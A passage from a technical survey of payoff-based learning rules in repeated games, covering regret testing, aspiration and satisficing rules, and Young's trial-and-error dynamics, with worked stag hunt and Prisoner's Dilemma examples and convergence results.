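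Germano and Lugosi extended the method to more players and obtained stronger convergence. Their players sometimes draw a new mixed action even without regret. In a further version, they also lengthen the days and tighten the tolerance on a fixed schedule, so they do not need to know which parameters suit the game. According to *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* (2007), the mixed actions converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one in generic finite games. The 2004 working paper had described the procedure as working for finite games in general.

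Talebi's schedule for this version would be useless in practice. In the fourth stage, where ε = 1/16, each day lasts more than 20 billion periods and there are over 450,000 days. The players must also move to the next stage together, and Talebi conjectures that the method fails otherwise. In his simulations of the simpler version, players stayed near whichever mixed equilibrium they found first. These results are best read as existence proofs. Foster and Young themselves warn against taking regret testing literally as a model of behaviour.

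### Paths on which satisfied players stay put

Under regret testing with accurate averages, only dissatisfied players change their mixed actions. In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024), Yongacoglu, Arslan, Pavel and Yüksel study what can happen under this restriction alone. A satisficing path is a sequence of mixed-action profiles in which any player who is playing a best reply keeps the same mixed action in the next step. The other players may keep theirs or switch to any other, including a worse one.

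Earlier work had shown that every starting point has a satisficing path to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games and in symmetric games with any number of players. Yongacoglu and co-authors proved the same for all finite games.

Matching pennies shows why it helps to let dissatisfied players choose strategies other than best replies. At (heads, heads), the row player wins and stays put. If the column player switches to its best reply, tails, it becomes satisfied, and only the row player can move. If they always switch to best replies, the players therefore cycle through the four pure profiles forever. Suppose the column player instead shows tails with probability 0.6. The row player would now do better with tails, and the column player would do better by always showing tails. Both are dissatisfied, so both may switch to playing heads and tails with equal probability, which is the equilibrium.

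Hart and Mas-Colell had made a related point about Jordan's game, in which each player has two actions. Players who only avoid whichever action is currently worst are therefore restricted to best replies, and they never reach the equilibrium.

If players can use only pure actions, a satisficing path to equilibrium need not exist. No such path leads to (Pass, Pass) from the other profiles of the game above, which is why one period of recall fails there. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives a three-player game with a single pure equilibrium that players cannot reach from any profile at which exactly two of them are satisfied. The cause is again indifference, since nothing compels a player with several best replies to switch between them. In two-player games, a strict pure equilibrium guarantees a path from every profile. Hart and Mas-Colell's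 example without ties shows that this guarantee does not extend to three players.

Players may not follow a path to equilibrium even when one exists. If they never change their strategies, they are also on a satisficing path, even away from equilibrium. A learning rule still needs random search to find the right moves, and a way for players to tell whether they are making best replies. The theorem gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

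### How long the search takes

As Talebi reports, Hart and Mansour (2010) proved that for any uncoupled rule, there are games with a pure Nash equilibrium in which the rule fails to reach one in time polynomial in the number of players. The result also applies to completely uncoupled rules.

Players who don't know each other's payoffs may need a long time to find an equilibrium because they can communicate little through their actions. If *N* players have two actions each, each player's payoff function consists of 2^*N* numbers that only that player knows. Each player's action reveals at most one bit per period. If the players must exchange exponentially many bits to find an equilibrium, they need exponentially many periods, however much they compute between periods.

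Under the two-period rule, if a game with N players and two actions each has only one pure equilibrium, random play takes about 4^N periods to hit it twice in a row. That is about a million periods with 10 players and a trillion with 20. Germano and Lugosi's method also slows down exponentially as the number of players or actions grows.

Computation is a separate obstacle. Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that, under standard complexity assumptions, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time. He argues that interacting players cannot do so either, because together they amount to an algorithm.

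Correlated equilibria are much easier to approach. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching, players switch actions with probabilities proportional to their average regrets, and the frequencies of action profiles approach the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game. A variant achieves this using only each player's own payoffs. Talebi bounds the communication needed to reach an approximate correlated equilibrium, and this bound only slightly more than doubles when the number of players doubles.

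Players can reach an even weaker target without any bound on the time that depends on how many others there are. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by committing to a single action before receiving its recommendation. Hartline describes a rule called exponential weights, which favours actions with high total past payoffs. With *k* actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a player's expected regret per period after *n* periods is at most

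2 · √(ln *k*/*n*)

With two actions, this falls to 0.05 after about 1,110 periods, whatever the other players do. But the player must see what each of its actions would have earned.

Hart and Mas-Colell summarise the contrast, half in jest, as a "Coordination Conservation Law": coordination must come either from the equilibrium itself, as in a correlated equilibrium, or from the learning process. Convergence to correlated equilibrium, the easier target, also reveals less about current play. Talebi reproduces simulations of regret matching in matching pennies from Young's book *Strategic Learning and Its Limits* (2004). The frequencies of play over all periods settled down, but those over a couple of hundred periods stayed far from equilibrium for long stretches.

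## Aspiration levels that follow past payoffs

A player who sees only its own payoffs can judge whether a payoff is good enough, even though it can't check whether play is at an equilibrium. The economist Herbert Simon called choosing an option that is good enough "satisficing". In *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*, Stimpson and Goodrich describe a satisficing player as one that searches through its options until its payoff exceeds an aspiration level.

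Suppose a player in a stag hunt has an aspiration level of 3. If it chooses A and receives 5, it keeps choosing A. If the other player has switched to B, A yields only 1, and the player searches for a better action. It would never search if its aspiration level were 0.5, and it would keep searching forever if the level were 6. The aspiration level therefore has to suit the payoffs available in the game, and a player who doesn't know the game can only learn these from past payoffs.

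### Switching after a disappointment

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, studied two players who adjust their aspirations as they play. Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, applies the same rule to bargaining. After receiving a payoff *u*, a player with aspiration level α does the following:

1. If *u* is at least α, it repeats its action. Otherwise it switches with a probability that rises with the shortfall α − *u* but always stays below one.
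2. It moves its aspiration level towards the payoff: new α = λα + (1 − λ)*u*, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. With a small probability, a random shock then shifts the new aspiration level. Napel suggests that such shocks could come from the player's mood or from experience in other games.

In Napel's main simulation, the switching probability equals the shortfall up to a maximum of 0.3, and λ is 0.8. A stag hunter with an aspiration level of 3 who receives 1 from A switches with probability 0.3, and its aspiration level falls to 2.6. If it receives 5 instead, it keeps A and its aspiration level rises to 3.4. The same aspiration level applies to all actions, unlike the benchmark in Young's mood-based rule.

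Without shocks, play eventually settles on one action profile, and each player's aspiration level approaches its payoff there. This can happen at any profile. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 4 and a lone cooperator 0, two players whose aspiration levels have reached 1 are satisfied with mutual defection and keep defecting forever.

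Shocks change this. Karandikar and colleagues proved that both players cooperate most of the time in the long run if aspirations adjust slowly enough and shocks are rare enough. They also cover two-action games of coordination and common interest, where cooperation means the outcome best for both players. In the stag hunt this is (A,A), whereas the calculation for perturbed learning automata pointed to (B,B).

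### Why slow aspirations favour cooperation

Suppose both players defect and aspire to 1, and a shock raises the row player's aspiration level to 1.5. The row player is now dissatisfied and eventually tries cooperating. It receives 0 and soon goes back to defecting. But the column player received 4 while the row player cooperated, which raised its aspiration level above 1, so both are now dissatisfied with mutual defection. If they both switch to cooperating in the same period, each gets 3, which is more than either aspires to, and they keep cooperating.

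The reverse move, from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, is much harder. If a shock makes one of two cooperators defect, the other receives 0 and may start defecting too. Both then get 1 while still aspiring to about 3. They will accept mutual defection only if their aspirations fall almost to 1 before they both happen to switch back to cooperation at the same time.

With Napel's switching probabilities, two disappointed defectors need about 27 periods on average to reach mutual cooperation, as long as their aspirations stay between 1.3 and 3. If λ is 0.99, 27 payoffs of 1 in a row lower an aspiration level from 2.9 to only 2.45. If λ is 0.8, the same payoffs lower it to within 0.01 of 1, and by then the players have probably settled for defection.

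When several outcomes are efficient, the rule doesn't determine which one the players reach. In Napel's game, a proposer either offers an equal split, which gives both players 2, or makes a low offer. The responder can accept the low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1, or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Napel proved that disagreement disappears in the limit as shocks become rarer and aspirations adjust more slowly. But either division can prevail, depending on how large the shocks can be at each. In the main simulation, where each player received a shock every 20 periods on average, the players split equally in 62 percent of periods, the responder accepted a low offer in 37 percent, and they disagreed in 1.5 percent. A player earned more if its aspirations adjusted more slowly than the other's, because the other then tended to give in first.

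### Aspirations that steer action probabilities

*Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) models a player that stores a probability for each action. The player raises the probability of the action it took if the payoff exceeded its aspiration level, and otherwise shifts probability to other actions. This is also a probability-update scheme, but one in which a payoff can lower the probability of the action that produced it.

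The psychologists Bush and Mosteller proposed a rule of this kind in 1955. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, use a version for two actions. The player first turns its payoff into a stimulus *s* between −1 and 1:

*s* = (*u* − α) / [largest distance between α and any payoff the player can get]

It then changes the probability *x* of the action it took, using a learning rate ℓ between 0 and 1:

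new *x* = *x* + ℓ*s*(1 − *x*) if *s* is positive, and new *x* = *x* + ℓ*sx* if *s* is negative

A player in a stag hunt might have an aspiration level of 3, a learning rate of 0.1 and an equal chance of choosing A or B. If the player chooses A, a payoff of 5 raises the probability of A to 0.55, and a payoff of 1 lowers it to 0.45. If the aspiration level were below every payoff in the game, both payoffs would reinforce A, as under the Cross rule.

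### How cooperation survives a defection

The table follows two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with an aspiration level of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5. Both initially cooperate with probability 0.9, but the row player happens to defect in the first round.

| Round | Actions (row, column) | Payoffs | Row: chance of cooperating next | Column: chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
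| Start | | | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | D, C | 4, 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | D, D | 1, 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | C, C | 3, 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | C, C | 3, 3 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

After round 1, both players are more inclined to defect, the row player because it was pleased with its 4 and the column player because it was disappointed with its 0. When both defect, both are disappointed and become more likely to cooperate. The row player's advantage lasts for one round. Bendor and colleagues point out that this looks like the punishment of a defector in a repeated game, although neither player plans to punish anyone or even needs to know that the other exists.

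The sequence in the table is only one possibility. After round 1, the chance that both defect next is 30 percent, and the chance that exactly one does is about 50 percent, so cooperation can take longer to return. But mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players at this aspiration level. Izquierdo and colleagues report that, if players make no mistakes, their probabilities of cooperating converge to one.

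How long this takes depends heavily on the learning rate. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, the expected change in *p* is

ℓ(1 − *p*)(½ − *p* − *p*²)

On average, *p* rises when it is below about 0.37 and falls when it is above, so the players are pulled towards 0.37. They escape only through a lucky run of mutual cooperation. With a learning rate of 0.5, a short run is enough. Starting from 0.9, the chance that neither player ever defects again is 44 percent. In Izquierdo and colleagues' simulations with this rate, nearly all pairs that started at 0.5 were almost certain to cooperate after 512 periods. With a rate of 1/16, the players were still close to 0.37 after two million periods. Slow changes in action probabilities can therefore postpone cooperation almost indefinitely, whereas slow changes in aspirations help players to reach it.

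A low aspiration level can make defection more durable than cooperation. At an aspiration level of 0.5, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the players. Pairs who started with a 0.9 probability of cooperating settled on cooperation about 70 percent of the time when they made no mistakes. But when players occasionally took the wrong action by accident, mutual defection appeared to be the only stochastically stable outcome in the simulations. One mistaken defection can break up cooperation, whereas a player who cooperates by mistake among defectors receives 0 and becomes less likely to cooperate again.

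### Which outcomes can persist

Izquierdo and colleagues choose the aspiration level themselves, while Bendor and colleagues require it to equal the player's long-run average payoff. In *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (1998), Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray model successive generations of players, each basing its aspirations on the average payoffs of earlier generations. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (2001), the same two players play throughout and adjust their aspirations between rounds of many periods each.

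By itself, this requirement excludes no pure outcome, since players who expect exactly what they get have no reason to change. Bendor and colleagues therefore also ask whether an outcome survives small random changes in the players' action probabilities. The pure outcomes that do so meet two conditions:

- **The outcome is individually rational.** Each player gets at least its maxmin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a single action whatever the other does.
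- **The outcome is Pareto-efficient or a protected Nash equilibrium.** It is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. A Nash equilibrium is protected if neither player loses when the other deviates.

An efficient outcome can persist if it gives both players strictly more than their maxmin payoffs. Any strict protected Nash equilibrium can also persist. Play converges to either kind of outcome from a range of initial aspirations.

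| Game and outcome | Individually rational? | Efficient? | Protected equilibrium? | Can it persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one defects | No: the cooperator gets 0 but could guarantee 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Stag hunt, (A,A) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stag hunt, (B,B) | Yes | No | No: a deviation cuts the other's payoff from 4 to 3 | No |

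At (B,B) in the stag hunt, a player who tries A also disappoints its partner, so both search and may find (A,A). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who tries cooperating during mutual defection gives the other a payoff of 4. If aspirations are fixed, this only strengthens the other's habit of defecting, and the first player soon defects again. In Karandikar and colleagues' model, aspirations change during play, so the same payoff raises the other player's aspiration level and makes it dissatisfied with mutual defection. Mutual defection can therefore last when aspirations are fixed, but not in their model.

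Protection can preserve even a very poor equilibrium. Suppose two players each get 10 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the player who chose B gets 3 and the other gets 0. (A,A) is payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but players who aspire to 2 can stay at (B,B) because B gives them at least 2 even when their partner tries A.

Bendor and colleagues also apply their conditions to firms that compete in prices or quantities without capacity limits. In these markets, the only pure outcomes that last involve maximal collusion. When two firms choose quantities, their stage-game equilibrium is not protected, because a firm that raises its output lowers its rival's profit.

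The conditions do not cover outcomes in which play keeps varying. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bendor and colleagues could not rule out lasting patterns in which one player defects more often and earns more than 3 on average, while the other earns between 1 and 3.

### New partners and larger groups

These results depend on the same two players meeting repeatedly. If players meet a new partner in every period, a defector keeps its gain, because the disappointed victim's reaction affects someone else. Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, model a large population of this kind with a shared aspiration level based on a statistic such as the average payoff, and find only partial cooperation.

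Larger groups face a similar problem even if their members never change. One player's defection has less effect on each of the others, and more players have to return to cooperation together. If each disappointed player switches with probability 0.3, the chance that all defectors switch in the same period is 0.09 for two defectors and about 1 in 170,000 for ten. Bendor and colleagues note that with infinitely many players, each too small to affect the others, play can settle only at a Nash equilibrium.

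### Starting high and searching at random

Stimpson and Goodrich turned Karandikar and colleagues' rule into an algorithm for any number of players and actions. A player repeats its action if the last payoff met its aspiration level, and otherwise picks among all its actions with equal probability. It still updates its aspiration level by averaging it with the latest payoff, but there are no shocks. Instead, all players start with high aspirations, which fall until some action profile satisfies everyone.

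In the stag hunt, two players who start with aspirations above 5 choose actions at random while their aspirations fall. When their aspirations are between 4 and 5, only (A,A) satisfies both players, and they play it with probability 1/4 in each period. If λ is 0.99 and they keep missing (A,A), their aspirations take about 56 periods to fall from 5 to 4, and the chance of missing it throughout is about 1 in 10 million. If λ is 0.9, the fall takes only about five periods, and the chance is above 20 percent.

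The starting level matters just as much. Suppose λ is close to 1 and both players choose their first action at random. If they start with aspirations of 3.5, (B,B) satisfies them too, and they are equally likely to settle on either equilibrium. If they start at 2, a player who chooses B is satisfied whatever the other does, so they reach (A,A) only if both choose A in the first period, which has probability 1/4. Pazgal (1997) likewise needed high initial aspirations to prove that satisficing players in games of mutual interest very probably reach the outcome that is best for everyone.

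Crandall and Goodrich (2004), in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, generalised this argument. With *n* players and *m* actions each, the players hit a particular action profile with probability at least 1/*m*ⁿ in each period in which they can reach it. If *T* such periods pass while only nearly efficient outcomes satisfy everyone, the chance of missing all of these outcomes is at most

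(1 − 1/*m*ⁿ)^*T*

*T* grows as λ approaches 1, so a high enough λ makes success as likely as desired. But if each player has two actions, a 99 percent chance of success requires 16 such periods with two players and about 4,700 with ten. Aspirations must therefore fall far more slowly in larger groups.

The theorem excludes games in which such periods may never occur. This can happen if one player has an action that pays fairly well whatever the others do. Once that payoff meets the player's aspiration level, the player stops searching, and the group may never try a combination that would be better for everyone.

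### Tests in a social dilemma

Stimpson and Goodrich tested the algorithm in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with *N* players. Each player divides *M* units between itself and the group and receives

(average contribution − *k* · own contribution) / (*M*(1 − *k*))

where *k* is between 1/*N* and 1. Everyone gets 1 if all contribute everything and 0 if nobody contributes, but each player always gains by contributing less. The players in the tests did not know the payoff formula and could not see one another's contributions.

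Pairs of satisficing players with *k* = 0.6 and initial aspirations between 1.5 and 2 earned close to the maximum when *M* was small. Their payoffs fell somewhat as *M* grew, mainly because they settled for outcomes near full cooperation rather than reaching it. With ten players and moderate values of *M*, the average payoff dropped towards 0.5, the payoff expected from completely random contributions.

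Q-learners with logit choice usually ended up contributing nothing, although some groups cooperated. Stimpson and Goodrich also considered players who forecast the others' contributions and choose by the logit rule. The forecasts make no difference in this game, because withholding a unit gains a player the same amount whatever the others contribute. Five such players, with *M* = 3 and *k* = 0.6, earned 0.5 on average if they ignored payoffs and 0.012 if they responded to them strongly.

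### Is missing the equilibrium a failure?

Stimpson and Goodrich reject the stage-game equilibrium as a goal for players who meet repeatedly. They want a learner that reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome when playing others of its kind and that selfish players cannot exploit.

Bendor and colleagues' model gives one reason to doubt that cooperation is simply an error. In the model, a single player facing a fixed environment without randomness always ends up with its highest possible payoff, provided that its aspirations are consistent with its long-run average payoff. It therefore does not overlook better actions when their payoffs don't change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain from defecting disappears because the other player reacts. By contrast, the Q-learners that cooperate under random experiments rely on outdated estimates of the value of defecting.

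None of these theorems shows that following the rule is a best reply to a partner who follows it. Napel's simulations suggest that it often isn't, because a player can earn more by being more stubborn than its partner. An outcome that is efficient for the players may also be bad for others, as when firms collude at their customers' expense.

Satisficing can protect a player from exploitation in some games. Against someone who always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a satisficing player with high initial aspirations lowers them until the payoff of 1 from defecting is good enough, and then defects for good. However, Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, found that the algorithm does not offer this protection in every game against every opponent. They therefore added random shifts that return a player's aspirations to levels that have brought high payoffs. This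 version, called SALT, also removes the dependence on initial aspirations and is efficient in most games when all players use it.

SALT provably earns a player nearly its maxmin payoff or more in the long run, whatever the others do. Here the maxmin payoff is the most a player can guarantee by always playing the same action. In matching pennies either action can lose every time, so SALT's guarantee is close to −1, while a player who shows heads at random half the time can guarantee an expected payoff of 0.

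## Benchmark payoffs and the search for pure Nash equilibria

A satisficing player may settle for an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the stage game. A player with a benchmark action and payoff can instead test whether another action pays more. If no player can gain by switching actions alone, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

### Simple experimentation

Marden, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*, study a rule they call simple experimentation. In each period, a player takes its benchmark action with probability 1 − ε and picks one of its actions uniformly at random with probability ε. It then updates its benchmarks:

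- If it tried a different action and received more than its benchmark payoff, that action and payoff become its new benchmarks.
- If it tried a different action and did not receive more, it keeps its old benchmarks.
- If it took its benchmark action, the payoff it received becomes its new benchmark payoff.

Because of the last step, a fall in payoff never makes the player search. A stag hunter who expected 5 from A and receives 1 expects 1 from then on.

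Marden and colleagues prove that this is enough in weakly acyclic games. For any probability *p* below one, if ε is small enough, the players are at a pure Nash equilibrium with probability at least *p* in every sufficiently late period. From any other profile, a sequence of improving moves leads to an equilibrium, and each move needs only one experiment by the right player. Leaving an equilibrium takes at least two experiments, at the same time or in quick succession. When experiments are rare, the players therefore spend far more time at equilibria than elsewhere.

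In the stag hunt, one successful experiment leads from (A,B) to either equilibrium. The players leave (B,B) if both try A in the same period, since each then receives 5 instead of 4. They leave (A,A) if they try B in consecutive periods. If the row player tries B first, the column player receives 1 and lowers its benchmark payoff to 1. If the column player then tries B in the next period, it receives 3 and adopts B, although it had received 5 from A before the row player's experiment. Either player can start this sequence, but only half of the resulting mismatches lead to (B,B). The players are therefore equally likely to move from either equilibrium to the other, and they spend half their time at each as ε goes to zero.

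Marden and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a network with two congestible roads, where the travel time is the number of drivers on the road divided by 1,000, and two roads that always take 1. Each ordinary route uses one road of each kind, but a link that takes no time lets drivers use both congestible roads. With ε at 0.25 percent, nearly all drivers were using the link within 10,000 periods. At this equilibrium every trip takes 2, compared with 1.5 if the drivers split equally between the two ordinary routes. Charging each driver a toll equal to the delay they cause others cut the total travel time from 2,000 to about 1,500.

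The simulated drivers came close to the equilibrium but did not often play it exactly. With four routes to choose from, all 1,000 drivers take their benchmark routes in only about 15 percent of periods at this experiment rate. For that figure to reach 99 percent, each driver could try another route only about once in 100,000 periods.

### Where simple experimentation gets stuck

In games that are not weakly acyclic, players who move only when they gain may never find an existing equilibrium. Young, in *Strategic Learning*, gives this example:

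| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **2** | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (3,3). In each of the four profiles at the top left, one player can gain by switching between actions 1 and 2, so improving moves form a cycle. Each player's payoff is at most 1 from action 3 and at least 1 from actions 1 and 2, so a player whose benchmark action is 1 or 2 will never adopt action 3, however often the player tries it.

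The trap is the same as in matching pennies with passing, because exactly one player has a better reply at every profile outside (3,3). In *Generalizing Better Response Paths and Weakly Acyclic Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues (2024) describe a class of games wider than the weakly acyclic ones, for learners who experiment whenever they fail to best respond. But to escape from Young's example, a player must also search when it is already making a best reply. A drop in its payoff can prompt this search.

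### Interactive trial and error

Young distinguishes two kinds of error. A player makes an active error if it tries an action that turns out to be no better, and a passive error if it keeps an action that has become worse because another player changed its own. Simple experimentation corrects only active errors, whereas Young's interactive trial and error also responds to passive ones by giving each player a mood.

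| Mood and action taken | Payoff | Next mood and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| **Content**, tries another action (probability ε) | Above benchmark | Content; adopts the new action and payoff |
| | Equal or below | Content; no change |
| **Content**, takes benchmark action (probability 1 − ε) | Above benchmark | Hopeful; no change |
| | Equal | Content; no change |
| | Below | Watchful; no change |
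| **Hopeful**, takes benchmark action | Above benchmark | Content; adopts the new payoff |
| | Equal | Content; no change |
| | Below | Watchful; no change |
| **Watchful**, takes benchmark action | Above benchmark | Hopeful; no change |
| | Equal | Content; no change |
| | Below | Discontent; no change |
| **Discontent**, takes a random action | Any | Content with probability φ, adopting that action and payoff; otherwise discontent, no change |

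The response function φ gives the probability that a discontent player becomes content, which may depend on the payoff the player has just received and on its old benchmark payoff. Young finds it natural for φ to rise with the new payoff and fall with the old benchmark. The proof only requires φ to be bounded away from zero and one, so a discontent player may reject a good action or accept a bad one.

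The hopeful and watchful moods make the player wait for a second period before it reacts to a change it did not cause. This prevents a player's single experiment from disrupting everyone else's play. Young chose a wait of one period for convenience, and any fixed number of periods would work.

With these moods, the players can escape from the circle in the example. Suppose both are content at (1,1), and the column player tries action 2. It receives 3 and adopts the action, which cuts the row player's payoff from 3 to 2. After two such payoffs, the row player becomes discontent. If it then chooses action 3 twice in a row, the column player receives 1 both times and becomes discontent too. Both can then choose action 3 in the same period and become content there. The escape requires one experiment, and each later step has a probability above a fixed minimum, however small ε is.

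For the general theorem, Young assumes that the game is interdependent. Formally, for every group *S* that contains some but not all players, and every action profile *a*, there must be a player *i* outside *S* and alternative actions *a*′ for the group such that

*u*ᵢ(*a*′_*S*, *a*_−*S*) ≠ *u*ᵢ(*a*)

Here *a*_−*S* stands for the unchanged actions of everyone outside the group. Any game without tied payoffs meets this condition, and many games with ties do too.

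Young's theorem applies to every finite interdependent game with at least one pure Nash equilibrium. For any δ > 0, if the experimentation rate ε is small enough, the players are at a pure equilibrium at least 1 − δ of the time. Young uses the same letter for δ and ε, but they cannot in general be equal, because at a strict equilibrium with two players, experiments alone disrupt play in about 2ε of all periods.

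The theorem holds for two-player games without the interdependence condition, so it also covers a stag hunt in which hunting a hare gives the same payoff whatever the other player does. With three or more players, some condition is necessary, as the earlier example of a player who always receives 1 shows. But interdependence is stricter than necessary, because if the players fall into separate groups that do not affect one another, each group can find its own equilibrium.

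### Counting experiments

The proof uses the resistance of transitions between states. A transition has resistance *k* if its probability is proportional to ε^*k* for small ε. Under this rule, *k* is the number of experiments the transition requires.

Without experiments, the players eventually enter a recurrence class, a set of states they cannot leave. Here each recurrence class is a single state in which everyone is content and every benchmark payoff is correct. The players can reach such a state from any other within three periods, without an experiment, if any discontent players happen to choose their benchmark actions and become content while the others repeat theirs.

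If the benchmark actions do not form an equilibrium, some player has a better action and can find it with one experiment. If this hurts nobody else, the benchmark payoffs rise, which can happen only finitely many times before the players reach an equilibrium. If it hurts another player, that player becomes discontent and starts to choose at random.

Interdependence now lets discontent spread. The discontent players can always change the payoff of some player who is not yet discontent. If they lower it for two periods, that player becomes discontent too. If they can only raise it, they may do so for two periods, until the player expects the higher payoff, and then return to their former actions. The payoff then falls below what the player expects, and the player becomes discontent. Once everyone is discontent, they can all choose the same equilibrium by chance and become content. The total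 resistance up to this point is 1.

At an equilibrium, a single experiment never raises the experimenter's payoff, so the experimenter keeps its benchmarks. Other players may become hopeful or watchful, but if nobody experiments in the next period, their payoffs return to their previous levels and they become content again. Any lasting change therefore requires a second experiment, so leaving an equilibrium has a resistance of at least 2.

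As in Chasparis's calculation for perturbed learning automata, the long-run outcome is the state with the lowest total resistance. The total for a state *z* is the resistance summed over the transitions in its lowest-resistance tree. A tree for *z* contains one transition out of every other recurrence class, and following these transitions always leads to *z*.

Any tree rooted at a non-equilibrium state *z* can be changed into a tree with lower total resistance rooted at an equilibrium *e*. The change adds a path from *z* to *e*, with a resistance of 1 for each step, and removes the old transitions out of the states along the path. The old transitions out of the states between *z* and *e* had a resistance of at least 1 each, so replacing them doesn't raise the total. The new transition out of *z* adds 1, but removing the transition out of *e* subtracts at least 2. The trees with the least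 resistance are therefore rooted at equilibria, so only equilibria can be stochastically stable.

### Moods in the stag hunt

The table starts at (A,B), where the row player receives 1 and the column player 3. Letters in brackets show each player's benchmark action, followed by its benchmark payoff.

| Period | Actions | Payoffs | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Content (A, 1) | Content (B, 3) |
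| 1: row experiments | B, B | 4, 4 | Content (B, 4) | Hopeful (B, 3) |
| 2 | B, B | 4, 4 | Content (B, 4) | Content (B, 4) |

One experiment has led to (B,B). If the column player had tried A instead, the players would have reached (A,A) in the same way. If both players experiment equally often, the two outcomes are equally likely.

The next table shows a way out of (A,A).

| Period | Actions | Payoffs | Row player | Column player |
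|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Content (A, 5) | Content (A, 5) |
| 1: row experiments | B, A | 3, 1 | Content (A, 5) | Watchful (A, 5) |
| 2: row experiments | B, A | 3, 1 | Content (A, 5) | Discontent |
| 3 | A, B | 1, 3 | Watchful (A, 5) | Content (B, 3) |
| 4 | A, B | 1, 3 | Discontent | Content (B, 3) |
| 5 | B, B | 4, 4 | Content (B, 4) | Hopeful (B, 3) |
| 6 | B, B | 4, 4 | Content (B, 4) | Content (B, 4) |

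If the row player had not experimented again in period 2, the column player would have received 5 and become content. The same sequence with the actions exchanged leads from (B,B) to (A,A), so it takes two experiments to leave either equilibrium. The minimum-resistance tree for each equilibrium has a total resistance of 4, made up of 2 for leaving the other equilibrium and 1 for leaving each mismatched profile. The minimum total for a mismatched profile is 5. Both equilibria are therefore stochastically stable, even though one pays more than the other.

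How the players divide their time between the two equilibria depends on details that resistance does not capture. Suppose φ is always 1/2. After one player experiments twice in a row at either equilibrium, the players end up at the other with probability 8/21, or about 38 percent. They can also leave (B,B) by both trying A in the same period, since each then receives 5 and adopts A immediately. If both try B at (A,A), each receives only 4 and keeps A. Per period, the players move from (A,A) to (B,B) with probability about 0.76ε² and back with probability about 1.76ε². They therefore spend about 70 percent of their time at (A,A), and this share does not approach 100 percent as ε shrinks.

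The share of time players spend at each equilibrium depends on the response function. Talebi simulated the rule with three response functions in a two-player game whose pure equilibria pay (2, 2) and (1, 4). With ε at 0.01, the players spent between about 12 and 71 percent of their time at the first equilibrium. Players who do not know the game could hardly choose a function that leads them to the equilibrium they prefer, and the rule needs further changes to reliably favour efficient equilibria.

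### Waiting times, exact payoffs and games without a pure equilibrium

Rare experiments keep players at an equilibrium longer but also delay their arrival. Two stag hunters who are content at (A,B) take about 50 periods to leave it if ε is 0.01, and about 500 if ε is 0.001. With φ at 1/2, they then stay at (B,B) for about 5,700 periods in the first case and 570,000 in the second before moving to (A,A). Players can't avoid this trade-off by ceasing to experiment, because by Babichenko's theorem no completely uncoupled rule can make them settle permanently at a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one.

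Gaveau, Le Martret and Assaad (2017), in *Performance Analysis of Trial and Error Algorithms*, measured such delays for a later variant of Young's rule. Each player picks a resource, such as a radio channel, and receives 1 if nobody else picks it and 0 otherwise. They worked with a simplified version of the process because the full one has 373,248 states even with three players and three resources. In their calculations, the expected time to reach an outcome with the highest total payoff grew as a power of 1/ε and as a power of the number of players.

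That game is easy because every assignment of players to separate resources is an equilibrium. If a game has only one equilibrium, discontent players have to find it by chance. With ten players, two actions each and φ at 1/2, the chance that all ten choose their equilibrium action and become content in the same period is about one in a million.

Hart and Mansour's exponential lower bound for uncoupled rules means that cleverer search would not help in the worst case. Potential games can also be hard, even though every improving move raises the potential. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) showed in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* that players with two actions each may need to exchange a number of bits that grows exponentially in the square root of the number of players, even to find a mixed equilibrium. The result extends to congestion games, which include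 the commuters' problem.

Approximate equilibria of potential games are much easier to find than exact ones. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that *n* players who take turns making best replies reach an ε-equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to *n*/ε. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium can take exponentially long in general games.

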